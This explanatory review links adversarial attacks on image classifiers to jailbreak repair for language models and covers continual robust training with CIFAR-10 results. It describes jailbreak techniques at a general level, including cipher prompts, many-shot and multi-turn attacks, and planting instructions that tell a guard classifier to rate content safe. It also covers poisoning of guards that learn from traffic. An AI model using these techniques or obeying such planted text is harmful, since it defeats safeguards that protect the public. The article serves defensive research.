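# Patching jailbreaks in deployed language models: lessons from image classifiers that adapt to new attacks

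## What happens when a defended model meets a new kind of attack?

Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and large language models, which read and write text, can both be deliberately attacked. Attackers fool image classifiers with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, often imperceptible changes that make the model misclassify them. They use jailbreaks on language models. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets the model to give help its developer trained it or set it up to refuse.

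Before release, developers defend image classifiers and language models against the attacks they know about, but attackers keep inventing new ones afterwards. An attack type is a family of attacks that share a method, such as small spatial warps of an image or role-play prompts. A defence against one type often does little against another. Researchers have worked on this problem in image classifiers for more than a decade, and developers of language models now face their own version of it.

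### One altered picture

CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of small colour pictures in ten categories. Each picture measures 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Given a picture of a ship, an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate whether raising or lowering each number makes the answer "ship" less likely. The attacker changes every number slightly in that direction, recalculates, and repeats, keeping each number within 8 of its original value. A person still sees a ship, but an undefended classifier may answer "truck" because thousands of changes, each too small to notice, add up.

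An attacker does not always need a copy of the target model. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) recounts that Szegedy and colleagues, in the first systematic study of images altered to fool classifiers, showed that the same altered image may also fool other models trained independently.

The cap of 8 on each number defines one attack type, ℓ∞-bounded noise ("ell-infinity"), which limits the largest change to any single value. Another type, ℓ2-bounded noise, limits the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares), so the attacker may alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. This research also often uses StAdv, which warps the picture by slightly shifting the positions of pixels, and ReColor, which shifts its colours. A warp can look harmless and still far exceed the noise limits, because moving a dark edge sideways by a fraction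 of a pixel may change the values along that edge by much more than 8.

### Adversarial training and its limit

The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, write it in its usual form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

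Here x is a picture, y its correct label, f the classifier with adjustable parameters θ, and L the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The inner step searches S, the set of changes the attacker may make, for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts θ to reduce that loss, averaged over the training pictures. The developer has to specify S before training starts, and the formula gives no reason to expect protection against changes outside it.

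Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on ℓ2-bounded noise and then attacked it in four ways. It classified 91.2% of unaltered test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack, was 69.7% against the noise it had trained on, 44.9% against ReColor, 28.4% against ℓ∞-bounded noise and 2.1% against StAdv. A second model, trained on ℓ∞-bounded noise, had 59.4% robust accuracy against ℓ2-bounded noise, so some protection carries over to a closely related type of attack. Against StAdv, its robust accuracy was only 6.3%.

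### Why the worst attack matters more than the average

Those scores measure each attack separately. A real attacker can try several attacks and keep whichever works. Union accuracy accounts for this by measuring the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every attack in a set. Suppose a classifier is tested on ten pictures under two attacks, and each correct answer gets a tick.

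| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under noise | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 60% |
| Under a warp | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 50% |
| Under both | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 10% |

Robust accuracy is 60% against noise and 50% against warps, but only picture 6 survives both, so union accuracy is 10%. If the pictures broken by the two attacks had overlapped as much as possible, union accuracy would have been 50%. In general, union accuracy over two attacks is at most the lower of the two scores and at least their sum minus 100% (or zero, if that is negative). The average of the two scores, 55% here, does not show where in that range a model falls.

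The ℓ2-trained classifier averaged 36.3% accuracy over the four attacks, but its union accuracy was only 1.2%. When Dai and colleagues tested a model trained the same way against twelve attacks, its average accuracy was 44.3% and its union accuracy was 0.1%.

The same arithmetic applies to language models if ten harmful requests replace the ten pictures and the attacker tries a role-play prompt and an encoded prompt for each. With the pattern in the table, role-play succeeds on four requests and encoding on five. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that get the harmful output, is then nine in twenty, or 45%. But an attacker who tries both methods gets nine of the ten harmful answers. A low average attack success rate is therefore less reassuring than it looks if attackers can switch methods freely.

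### The 2023 benchmark, and what has changed since

The broadest test of this kind on image classifiers is *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), which ran nine attack types, each at 20 strengths, against 16 defended CIFAR-10 models. ItScores models by competitiveness ratio, which is a model's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the accuracy a reference model reaches after adversarial training on the same attack. Its two leaderboards rank models by their average ratio and their worst ratio.

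The best average ratio was 67.76, and the best worst-case ratio was 3.30. Since the reference model cannot exceed 100% accuracy, the leading defence got at most 3.3% of pictures right under its worst attack, while guessing among ten categories would get 10%. A classifier can do worse than guessing because the attacker alters each picture to produce a wrong answer. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) later quoted the score as 3.3% robustness, which slightly overstates the model's accuracy.

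The test was severe because none of the 16 models had trained on all the attacks, and the worst case is the minimum over 180 combinations of attack type and strength. Still, the usual remedies did not help much. In experiments with models trained on a perceptual measure of image change, Dai and colleagues found that smaller networks generally beat larger ones. Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst one. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average but barely changed the worst case. Attacks that move pixels, such as StAdv, were generally the hardest to withstand.

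There is no directly comparable update to the 3.30 figure. Wang and colleagues, whose method picks one attack at a time to train on, tested it on the same benchmark with four network designs but report only average ratios, from 51.9 to 61.9. These are below the 2023 leader's, but that leader used extra training data, and Wang and colleagues aimed largely to reduce the compute needed for training. A review, *Auto-ART* (2026), still ranks worst-case robustness to multiple attacks as the field's most significant gap. Its chief evidence is the 2023 benchmark, so the ranking shows that the problem remained open in the literature but adds no new measurement.

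Xie, He and Fang (2026) report more hopeful results in *TaFD*, but under easier conditions. They trained and tested on the same five attacks, mostly at fixed settings, so the defender knew every attack in advance. On CIFAR-10, their best model averaged 53.6% robust accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 33.3% under ℓ∞-bounded noise, the attack it handled worst, which is still well above guessing. Union accuracy over the five attacks could be no higher than 33.3%.

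One reason not to train a model on every attack is that protections can conflict. Xie and colleagues compared existing methods on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories, after training each on noise and colour attacks together. One method had 25.5% accuracy against ℓ∞-bounded noise and 2.9% against a colour attack called ACE, while another had 4.7% against the noise and 30.3% against ACE.

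The explanation concerns the gradient g, the list of numbers that records how strongly the loss reacts to each pixel value. Resisting noise requires g to be short, and resisting colour shifts requires g to have no component along the directions in which colours change. The classifier must also react enough to the features that identify the object. If the vector u represents those features and C is the required reaction, the shortest possible g has length C/‖u‖. If g must also have no component along the colour directions, then in ordinary Euclidean geometry the minimum length becomes C divided by the distance from u to the space those directions span. That distance is less than ‖u‖ whenever colour carries some of the useful information, so the minimum length rises and small noise does more damage. In other words, a classifier that can't use colour must depend more on everything else. The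 proof covers only small changes, to first order, but it is consistent with the uneven scores.

### Jailbreaks, and where a defence can sit

Jailbreaks also come in types, and Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested six of them in *Rapid Response*. In one, a second language model repeatedly rewrites a refused prompt until a version works. In another, the attacker hides the harmful request inside a harmless-looking task, such as completing a document. In a third, the attacker asks the model to add a warning to dangerous material instead of refusing. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying, and multi-turn attacks approach the forbidden topic gradually over a conversation. Cipher attacks write the request in a cipher.

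A developer can defend a language model by training it to refuse harmful requests, or by adding a guard classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that screens the language model's inputs or outputs. Peng and colleagues worked with input guards, which add little delay and let the answer appear on the user's screen as the model writes it. A guard can mistakenly let a jailbreak through, which raises the attack success rate, or block an innocent user, which raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs flagged as harmful. Developers have to balance the two rates, because a guard that blocked everything would bring the attack success rate to zero but be useless.

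Neither position has proved safe against a determined attacker. Peng and colleagues report that attackers publicly broke representation rerouting, a training method that had substantially improved robustness, within hours of its release. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) found close to 0% robustness for most of the deterministic defences it tested, including safety training and protective changes to the prompt. The attacker in that study was adaptive, meaning one who studies the current defence and changes the attack to beat it, and could also see the model's internal workings. Users of a closed commercial service can't see those workings, so the result describes the worst case rather than how often ordinary jailbreak attempts succeed against the leading models. The study also cautions that the defences may still have practical value.

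### From one-time defences to repair

Image researchers had already learned that a new defence's reported robustness can be too high. In 2020 Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, all but one were less robust than first reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points and eight by more than thirty. Peng and colleagues point out that attacks older than the defence were often enough to break it once someone tuned them properly, and they worry that the same pattern is emerging in language models.

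In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how the field defines success. The standard definition is a game in which the defender trains and releases a model, the attacker attacks it, and the defender wins if the error stays under a threshold. If the attacker wins, the game ends, and the defender can only start again with another method. In practice, a company might release a classifier that resists noise well, only for a research group to publish a spatial attack that defeats it some months later. The company still has a running system and now knows something about the attack. It needs a quick way to add protection against spatial attacks without losing its protection against noise. Dai and colleagues argue that a defence should come with such a procedure from the start. They call one version of this goal continual adaptive robustness, which means staying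 robust to known attacks and recovering within a set time when a new one is found.

Peng and colleagues reached a similar view in their work on language models. They proposed rapid response, which means training a defence against a whole class of jailbreaks soon after seeing a few examples.

Repair comes only after some attacks have succeeded. For a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, even one success might be too many, because a later fix can't take back an answer already given. Peng and colleagues accept that the approach depends on how quickly the provider notices a jailbreak and on how misuse actually unfolds, which they say needs more research. Dai and colleagues still want a released model to have some robustness to unseen attacks, to limit the damage done before the repair.

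## How alike are repairing an image classifier and repairing a language model?

Continual adaptive robustness gives a developer two limits on error and a deadline. In their 2025 paper, Dai and colleagues start from the attacks the developer knows about. If T(P) is the time at which the developer discovers attack P, the attacks known at time t form the set

$$K(t) = \{P : T(P) \le t\}$$

The loss of h_t, the model in use at time t, is

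$$\mathcal{L}(h_t,t) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{P \in K(t)} \ell\big(h_t(P(x,y,h_t)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where P(x, y, h_t) is the altered picture that attack P makes from picture x with label y. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, this loss is 100% minus the union accuracy over K(t). The developer meets the goal if, at every moment after release,

$$\mathcal{L}(h_t,t) \le \begin{cases} \delta_{\text{unknown}} & \text{if the developer discovered any attack less than } \Delta t \text{ ago} \\ \delta_{\text{known}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

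Here δ_known is the smaller limit, and Δt is the grace period for recovery. Suppose a developer tolerates a 5% loss in normal times and a 30% loss just after a discovery, with 24 hours to recover.

| Time | Event | Loss over known attacks | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The developer releases a classifier trained on two kinds of noise | 4% | 5% |
| Wednesday 14:00 | An attacker privately finds a warp that works | 4% | 5% |
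| Friday 10:00 | A research group publishes the warp | 28% | 30% |
| Saturday 06:00 | The developer releases an updated classifier | 4.5% | 30% |
| Saturday 10:00 | The grace period ends | 4.5% | 5% |

If the warp had pushed the loss to 35% on Friday, the developer would have failed at once, so the goal requires some protection against attacks that nobody has trained for. The developer would also have failed if the update had cut errors under warps to 3% but raised errors under noise to 8%, because the loss counts the worst attack on each picture. These limits are illustrative, and the ℓ2-trained classifier described earlier would exceed the 5% limit even under the noise it was trained on.

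On Wednesday the attack already works, but the loss doesn't change because K(t) contains only what the developer has discovered. The 2024 position paper by Dai and colleagues accounts for undiscovered attacks by tracking the attacker's methods separately. While the attacker has a method that the developer lacks, the loss over the attacker's set must stay within the larger limit. The 2024 definition also limits errors on unaltered pictures at all times, which the 2025 definition does not.

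### Learning the method or seeing only examples

Continual adaptive robustness assumes that the defender learns the attack's algorithm. For example, a developer who reads a paper on warping attacks can run the method on labelled training pictures and produce as many attacked examples as needed. In a harder problem, which Dai and colleagues call adversarial resilience, the defender sees only the attacked inputs that reach the deployed model.

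The timing is stricter too. The recovery period starts when the attacker gains the attack, so it includes the time the defender takes to notice. In the example, the deadline would have been Thursday at 14:00, 20 hours before the developer heard about the warp. When a new attack appears, the loss over older attacks must also stay within 5%, whereas the 2025 definition of continual adaptive robustness relaxes the limit for the whole set of attacks.

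A deployed model receives pictures without labels or unaltered originals, so the defender doesn't know the right answer or what the attacker changed. Adversarial training usually needs many examples, but the defender may have only a few. An attacker who knows that the defender learns from incoming pictures can also send misleading ones to damage the next version of the model, an attack called poisoning. Dai and colleagues proposed continual adaptive robustness as a simpler problem that avoids these difficulties.

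Jailbreak repair is usually closer to adversarial resilience. Peng and colleagues assume that the provider sees a few successful jailbreaks and recognises them only after the answers have reached users, because careful review may be too slow or expensive to run while the model is writing. Their benchmark uses another language model to decide which answers are harmful, so it tests learning from a few examples but mostly assumes that the provider can label them.

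Some jailbreak methods become public, and the system in *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) summarises attack strategies from newly published papers. It also stores prompts that passed its input check but produced answers that its output check caught.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a way to turn examples into something like a known method. At Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company with its own guard classifier, staff write a description of each new jailbreak technique and collect at least 30 examples. A language model derives rewriting rules from this material, and the system applies combinations of the rules to plain requests whose labels it already has. If s is such a request and o₁ to o_k are rules, the new training example is

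$$x = (o_k \circ \cdots \circ o_1)(s)$$

and it keeps the label of s. The defender can then generate labelled examples almost as freely as with warps. But if the rules miss part of the method, the training data will miss it too.

Learning from live traffic brings back the risk of poisoning. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard whose developers track where examples come from and limit how many they take from any one source. A newly observed attack can start an investigation, but it never changes the active policy automatically. These checks make poisoning harder but lengthen recovery time.

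### The same quantities for a language model

The formal goal carries over to language models if each quantity gets a new meaning.

| Quantity | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack set K(t) | Known ways to alter a picture, such as limited noise or small warps | Known jailbreak types, such as role-play prompts or ciphers |
| Loss | Share of pictures that the model gets wrong under at least one known attack | Share of harmful requests that the model answers under at least one known jailbreak |
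| Tolerated loss on known attacks | Small (5% in the example) | Small, and near zero for the most dangerous requests |
| Tolerated loss just after a discovery | Larger (30% in the example) | Larger, if a single harmful answer does limited damage |
| Clean accuracy | Share of unaltered pictures that the model gets right | Share of harmless requests that get a normal answer |
| Recovery time Δt | Time from discovery until an updated classifier meets the smaller limit | Time from discovery until a fix that meets the smaller limit is running everywhere the provider serves the model |

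*COPA* (2026) uses a similar growing set of attacks for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a language model reads. Attack variants arrive in stages, and after each stage the model must resist the new variant and all earlier ones.

Jailbreaks are harder to count. Chang and colleagues write that new variants appear almost daily. If a provider counted each one as a new attack, a 24-hour grace period could keep restarting, and under the 2025 definition the 5% limit might never apply. If the provider treats each variant as part of a type it already knows, the 5% limit applies from the start. How a provider groups jailbreaks therefore affects how strict the goal is.

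The loss in the table also isn't the best measure for every kind of misuse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, focus on universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field, because they reason that a non-expert would need many reliable answers to make a weapon. They invited 405 people to extract answers to ten such questions from a model behind guard classifiers, and nobody got more than six answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Six answers would be a 60% loss by the table's measure, but not a universal jailbreak.

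The larger limit may also be hard to meet. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard, Meta's guard classifier, was 20% to 60% less successful at stopping jailbreaks that were absent from its training. At the upper end, it would stop at most 40% of them, a loss of at least 60%.

### Jailbreaks have no clear boundary

An image attack type usually comes with a rule for what it may change. For ℓ2-bounded noise of size 0.5, the permitted pictures are

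$$T(x) = \{x' : \lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \le 0.5\}$$

A computer can check whether a picture belongs to this set, generate unlimited new members, and follow the model's gradient to look for the most damaging one.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, explain why jailbreaks have no equivalent of the rule that an altered picture must stay close to the original. Image researchers need that rule because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog changes the right answer, so it doesn't fool the classifier. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt looks like, so any text could be a jailbreak. Text also consists of separate units that an attacker can't adjust by tiny amounts, which makes automated search inefficient. Rando and colleagues cite 2024 work in which people still found stronger jailbreaks than automated methods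 did.

The missing boundary makes repair harder to do and to check. A developer who has trained a classifier on warps can search, at least approximately, for the worst remaining warp. A provider who has trained a guard on role-play prompts can test it on thousands more but has no comparable way to search the full range of such prompts. A low attack success rate on the test prompts is therefore weaker evidence that the repair worked.

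Text gives the defender one advantage, because a jailbreak prompt often shows the method behind it. Peng and colleagues can therefore ask a language model to summarise the strategy in one example and imitate it with a different harmful request. A single altered image without its original reveals much less about the algorithm that made it.

### "Harmful" is partly a policy choice

Warping an image of a ship doesn't change its correct label, but whether a language model's answer is harmful depends partly on the provider's rules. Sharma and colleagues write these rules in ordinary language, in a document they call a constitution. In their example for chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is harmless and explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is harmful. A language model then writes training examples of both kinds.

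Labels of this kind make it harder to tell whether a repair has worked. Researchers often use a language model to judge harm, but Rando and colleagues warn that many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A guard that resembles the judge can also score almost perfectly while missing the same attacks as the judge. *Persona Guardrail* hides the guard's decision from the judge, then sends every case where the two disagree, and a sample of those where they agree, to independent review.

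Policy also requires repairs that a classifier with ten fixed categories never needs. Ming and colleagues separate jailbreaks that are new in form from harmful requests that are new in content. For example, a bank may report that the guard lets through requests for help with gambling. These requests aren't disguised, but the guard needs an update because it never learned that category.

On the other hand, a language model's provider controls the rules, which makes a repair easier to start. The provider can rewrite a rule or temporarily block a narrow topic, while the developer of an image classifier can't change what counts as a ship. Some researchers also think jailbreaks are the simpler problem, because a model should never give certain answers, such as instructions for explosives. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so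 it is still difficult to define what a model must never answer and to test whether it does.

### Repairing a guard instead of the model

Image researchers usually retrain the classifier. The same parameters recognise objects and resist attacks, so an update can damage either ability. Jailbreak fixes often leave the language model unchanged. None of the five defences that Peng and colleagues tested retrains the language model. Four screen the prompt, and one adds text to it.

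Using a separate guard model makes repair easier. The guard that Ming and colleagues update has 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than a large commercial model, and retraining it takes much less computation than repeating the larger model's safety training. A separate guard also leaves the model's answers unchanged unless it blocks them, so the refusal rate on harmless requests measures nearly all the harm an update can do to ordinary users, apart from delay and added computation. That rate can be very low. Cunningham et al. (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that their system refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

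The refusal rate is a less complete measure when a provider changes the language model, as *COPA* does by training a small add-on called an adapter. The model may give worse answers without refusing more often. Rando and colleagues note that people use language models for an open-ended range of tasks, so no fixed test can cover everything that might get worse.

Attackers can also fool the guard. When Peng and colleagues tested many-shot jailbreaking, they added instructions to each example telling the guard to rate it as safe. Repairing the guard is the closest match to the image research, because the provider has to teach a classifier with two categories, harmful and harmless, to recognize a new attack without making it worse at what it already does well.

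### What each side can see

Tests of image classifiers often give the attacker the whole model. In the loss at the start of this section, the attack P(x, y, h_t) depends on the model h_t because the attacker can recalculate each change to an image after every update. But users of a closed commercial language model have to send their attempts to the provider, which can record them.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the developer of the Claude models uses this position. Anthropic runs powerful classifiers, which would be too slow for live use, to look for jailbreaks afterwards. Contractors watch public forums and black markets, and the company pays $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expects an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months,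 which leaves time to notice and respond.

Anthropic also predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks of this kind would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This prediction concerns total exposure, whereas the formal definition limits how long each recovery takes but not how often recoveries happen.

Monitoring makes repair easier because it can reveal an attack sooner, but only if the provider recognises the attack. The guard in *AdaptiveGuard* learns from prompts that look unlike its training data. Ming and colleagues point out that this kind of detection may never flag harmful requests in ordinary wording. Monitoring also can't help with a model that people download and run themselves. The developer sees none of their prompts and can't force them to install a fix.

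Repairs to closed models are harder for outsiders to judge. An image classifier that withstands an attacker with full access should also withstand a weaker attacker using the same attack type, but a language model that blocks a fixed collection of jailbreaks may still fail when someone changes the prompts. Rando and colleagues add that providers often update closed models without announcing it, so outside researchers may not know which version they tested.

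## How is an image classifier updated after a new attack is found?

When a developer learns of a new attack on an image classifier, the most direct response is to train a new classifier from scratch on every known attack. This is slow, taking Dai and colleagues up to 61 hours for four attacks on CIFAR-10, and the developer has to start again whenever another attack appears. Training once with a method meant to resist unseen attacks would avoid these updates, but the 2023 benchmark showed how badly such models can do under their worst attack. The 2025 paper by Dai and colleagues proposes a compromise called continual robust training, in which each update starts from the classifier already in use.

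### Initial training and short updates

Before release, the developer adversarially trains the classifier on the attacks known at that point. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, this initial training covered only ℓ2-bounded noise. It made 100 passes through the training images, with a ten-step search for a damaging change to each image.

When someone publishes a new attack, the developer fine-tunes the classifier, which means training it a little longer from its existing parameters. Dai and colleagues used ten passes, with a learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) a hundred times smaller than at the start of the initial training. The developer then releases the updated classifier and repeats the process when the next attack appears.

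During fine-tuning, the developer has to choose which attack to apply to each picture. Suppose the known attacks are ℓ2-bounded noise and the newer StAdv, which warps pictures. The simplest rule is to use only the newest attack, so the classifier trains only on warped pictures. Under the worst-attack rule, the developer makes a noisy copy and a warped copy of each picture and trains on whichever gives the higher loss. This optimizes directly for union accuracy, but it requires another altered copy of every picture for each additional known attack.

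Croce and Hein introduced a cheaper rule in 2022 for attacks with limited noise, and Dai and colleagues extended it to other attacks. The classifier learns from small batches of pictures, and the rule picks one attack at random for each batch. If err(P) is the running average of the loss under attack P, the rule picks P with probability

$$\Pr(P)=\frac{\mathrm{err}(P)}{\sum_{Q\in K(t)}\mathrm{err}(Q)}$$

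where K(t) is again the set of known attacks. With running errors of 0.3 under noise and 0.6 under warps, about a third of the batches get noise and two thirds get warps. If the classifier later does equally well against both, the batches split evenly. Like the worst-attack rule, this one replays old attacks, which is possible because the developer still has the algorithms that produce them.

### What happens without replay

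Fine-tuning on StAdv alone raised robust accuracy under that attack from 2.08% to 54.50%, but lowered accuracy under ℓ2-bounded noise from 69.70% to 45.45%. This loss of protection against earlier attacks is known as forgetting. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell, from 91.17% to 80.89%.

Some of the fall probably comes from a conflict between the two attacks. When Dai and colleagues trained a classifier from scratch on both, always using the worse one, its accuracy reached only 58.65% under ℓ2-bounded noise. On that comparison, forgetting accounts for about 13 of the 24 lost percentage points. Fine-tuning with the worst-attack rule avoided most of this forgetting, giving 57.07% under noise. It also gave 58.67% under StAdv, the newest attack, which was better than training on the newest attack alone.

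Without replay, accuracy under StAdv fell from 54.50% to 11.17% after fine-tuning on ℓ∞-bounded noise, then to 3.93% after fine-tuning on the colour attack ReColor. Union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all four attacks, ended at 2.49%. In a preliminary experiment in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, fine-tuning on single attacks also lowered the sum of the robust accuracies.

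### A penalty on movement in the logits

Replay is one remedy. Dai and colleagues add a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss that discourages some unwanted property. Their regulariser acts on the logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives each category before converting them to probabilities.

Take a classifier with three categories, ship, truck and cat. It gives an unaltered picture of a ship the logits (4, 1, 0), and an attack moves them to (2, 2, 0). Ship and truck are now tied. The logits have moved a distance of

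$$\lVert (2,2,0)-(4,1,0)\rVert_2=\sqrt{(-2)^2+1^2+0^2}\approx 2.24$$

Adversarial ℓ2 regularisation penalises this distance. For each training picture, it searches for the permitted change that moves the logits furthest, then averages the distances over the m training pictures:

$$R(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

Here h(x) is the list of logits for picture x, and C(x) is the set of altered versions that the attack permits. The "ℓ2" in the name refers to the distance between logits, so the penalty also works with attacks that warp the picture or change its colours. Training minimises the usual loss under attack plus λR(h), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A full search of C(x) would take a lot of computation, so the experiments approximate it with a single step.

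Adversarial training already discourages wrong answers, but the penalty also applies when the answer stays right. In the example, the classifier's probability for "ship" falls from about 94% to 47%, and the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss for classifiers, rises from 0.07 to 0.76. If λ is 0.5, the penalty adds 1.12. If the logits instead move from (8, 1, 0) to (6, 2, 0), the classifier still answers "ship" with about 98% probability, and its loss is only 0.02. The penalty is still 1.12 because the logits have moved just as far. Training therefore continues to make the logits steadier after the classifier has learned to answer correctly.

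A penalty that is too strong could also do harm, because a classifier that gave every picture the same logits would have a penalty of zero and be useless. The ordinary loss prevents this, and λ sets the balance between the loss and the penalty.

### The theorem behind the penalty

The mathematical case for the penalty is a bound on how much worse a classifier can do under one attack than under another. Let L₁ be the average loss under the attack that hurts more and L₂ the average loss under the other. Let r₁(x) and r₂(x) be the furthest that each attack can move the logits of picture x. For n independently drawn pictures, Dai and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

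$$L_1(h)-L_2(h)\;\le\; M_1\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_1(x_i)+r_2(x_i)\big)+D,\qquad D=M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

The sum measures how far the two attacks can move the logits on average. M₁ is the most the loss can change when the logits move by one unit, and M₂ is the largest possible loss. D accounts for the chance that the n pictures are unrepresentative, and it shrinks as n grows.

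The proof compares the two attacked versions of the same picture. The distance between their logits is at most the sum of their distances from the clean picture's logits. Multiplying this sum by M₁ limits the difference in loss, and a standard inequality for averages gives D. With 10,000 pictures, a maximum loss of 1 and ρ = 0.05, D is about 0.014. It should be twice as large, because the difference between two losses can run from −M₂ to M₂, a range of 2M₂, while the proof uses M₂. The correction makes little difference with this many pictures.

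A related result bounds the gap between the loss on clean pictures and the loss when the attacker picks the worse of the two attacks. This is closer to what a developer needs than a bound on the gap between the two attacks' losses, which can be nearly equal when both attacks are very successful. If clean loss is low and neither attack can move the logits far, the loss under the worse attack must also be fairly low.

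The bound requires a loss that has a maximum and doesn't jump when the logits move slightly (the second property is called Lipschitz continuity). Cross-entropy changes smoothly but has no maximum, because it grows without limit as the probability of the correct answer approaches zero. The 0–1 loss, which counts a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0, has a maximum but jumps. Moving the logits from (2.01, 2, 0) to (2, 2.01, 0), a distance of about 0.014, changes the loss from 0 to 1. Accuracy is based on the 0–1 loss, so the theorem gives a reason to try the penalty but doesn't guarantee any of the accuracies in the experiments. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that cross-entropy is unbounded and point out that the 0–1 loss is bounded, but the 0–1 loss still fails the continuity requirement.

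Even where the smoothness condition holds, the bound can be loose. Cross-entropy can change by at most √2 (about 1.41) per unit of distance, so the bound for a movement of 2.24 is 3.16. In the ship example, the actual change was 0.69.

The theorem also covers only one fixed classifier, whereas forgetting is a difference between the classifier before and after an update. If the developer knows only about ℓ2-bounded noise, the initial training can reduce r₁ but cannot directly control r₂, the movement caused by a warp that nobody has discovered. Experiments are needed to determine whether the penalty helps in either case.

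One experiment does support the link between movement and loss. Dai and colleagues took classifiers trained against ℓ2-bounded noise and fine-tuned them against StAdv for 25 passes. Larger movements accompanied a larger gap between the worst-attack loss and the clean loss, with or without a penalty. The clean loss fell in both cases, but the worst-attack loss fell with the penalty and rose without it.

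### Results on CIFAR-10

The main test introduced ℓ2-bounded noise, StAdv, ℓ∞-bounded noise and ReColor attacks, in that order. The table gives accuracies after initial training and after an update that used only StAdv.

| Classifier | Clean pictures | ℓ2 noise | StAdv | ℓ∞ noise | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, no penalty | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% |
| Initial, with penalty | 89.43% | 69.84% | 48.23% | 34.00% | 65.46% |
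| Updated on StAdv, no penalty | 80.89% | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% |
| Updated on StAdv, with penalty | 87.24% | 62.22% | 61.50% | 21.40% | 70.87% |

With the penalty, ℓ2 accuracy fell by about 8 points instead of about 24. The updated classifier was also more robust to StAdv and more accurate on clean pictures.

More surprisingly, using the penalty in initial training raised accuracy under StAdv from 2.08% to 48.23%, before the classifier had trained on any warped images. Clean accuracy fell by 1.74 points. The gain depends on the strength of the penalty. This run used λ = 1, and in a separate experiment with λ = 0.5, accuracy under StAdv reached only 17.44%. That experiment also tested the classifier against twelve attacks. The penalty raised union accuracy over all of them from 0.10% to 5.94%, so an attacker who could choose any of the twelve would still succeed on about 94% of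 images.

A penalty alone doesn't replace replay. After all four attacks had appeared, the classifier updated with the penalty on only the newest attack had 25.77% accuracy under StAdv and 19.20% union accuracy. The classifier updated with the penalty and sampled attacks had 58.50% and 34.92%, respectively. The next table compares the final classifiers. For methods that update in stages, total hours include the initial training and all three updates.

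| Method | Clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Union accuracy | Total hours | Hours for last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only, no penalty | 90.41% | 42.26% | 2.49% | 16.14 | 3.11 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 90.45% | 46.01% | 19.20% | 27.91 | 4.24 |
| Sampled attack, no penalty | 86.64% | 54.41% | 29.44% | 15.69 | 2.34 |
| Sampled attack, with penalty | 87.62% | 58.85% | 34.92% | 26.86 | 3.35 |
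| Worst attack, no penalty | 83.64% | 57.71% | 36.02% | 26.75 | 8.45 |
| From scratch, random attack | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.15 | 13.15 |
| From scratch, worst attack | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.09 | 61.09 |

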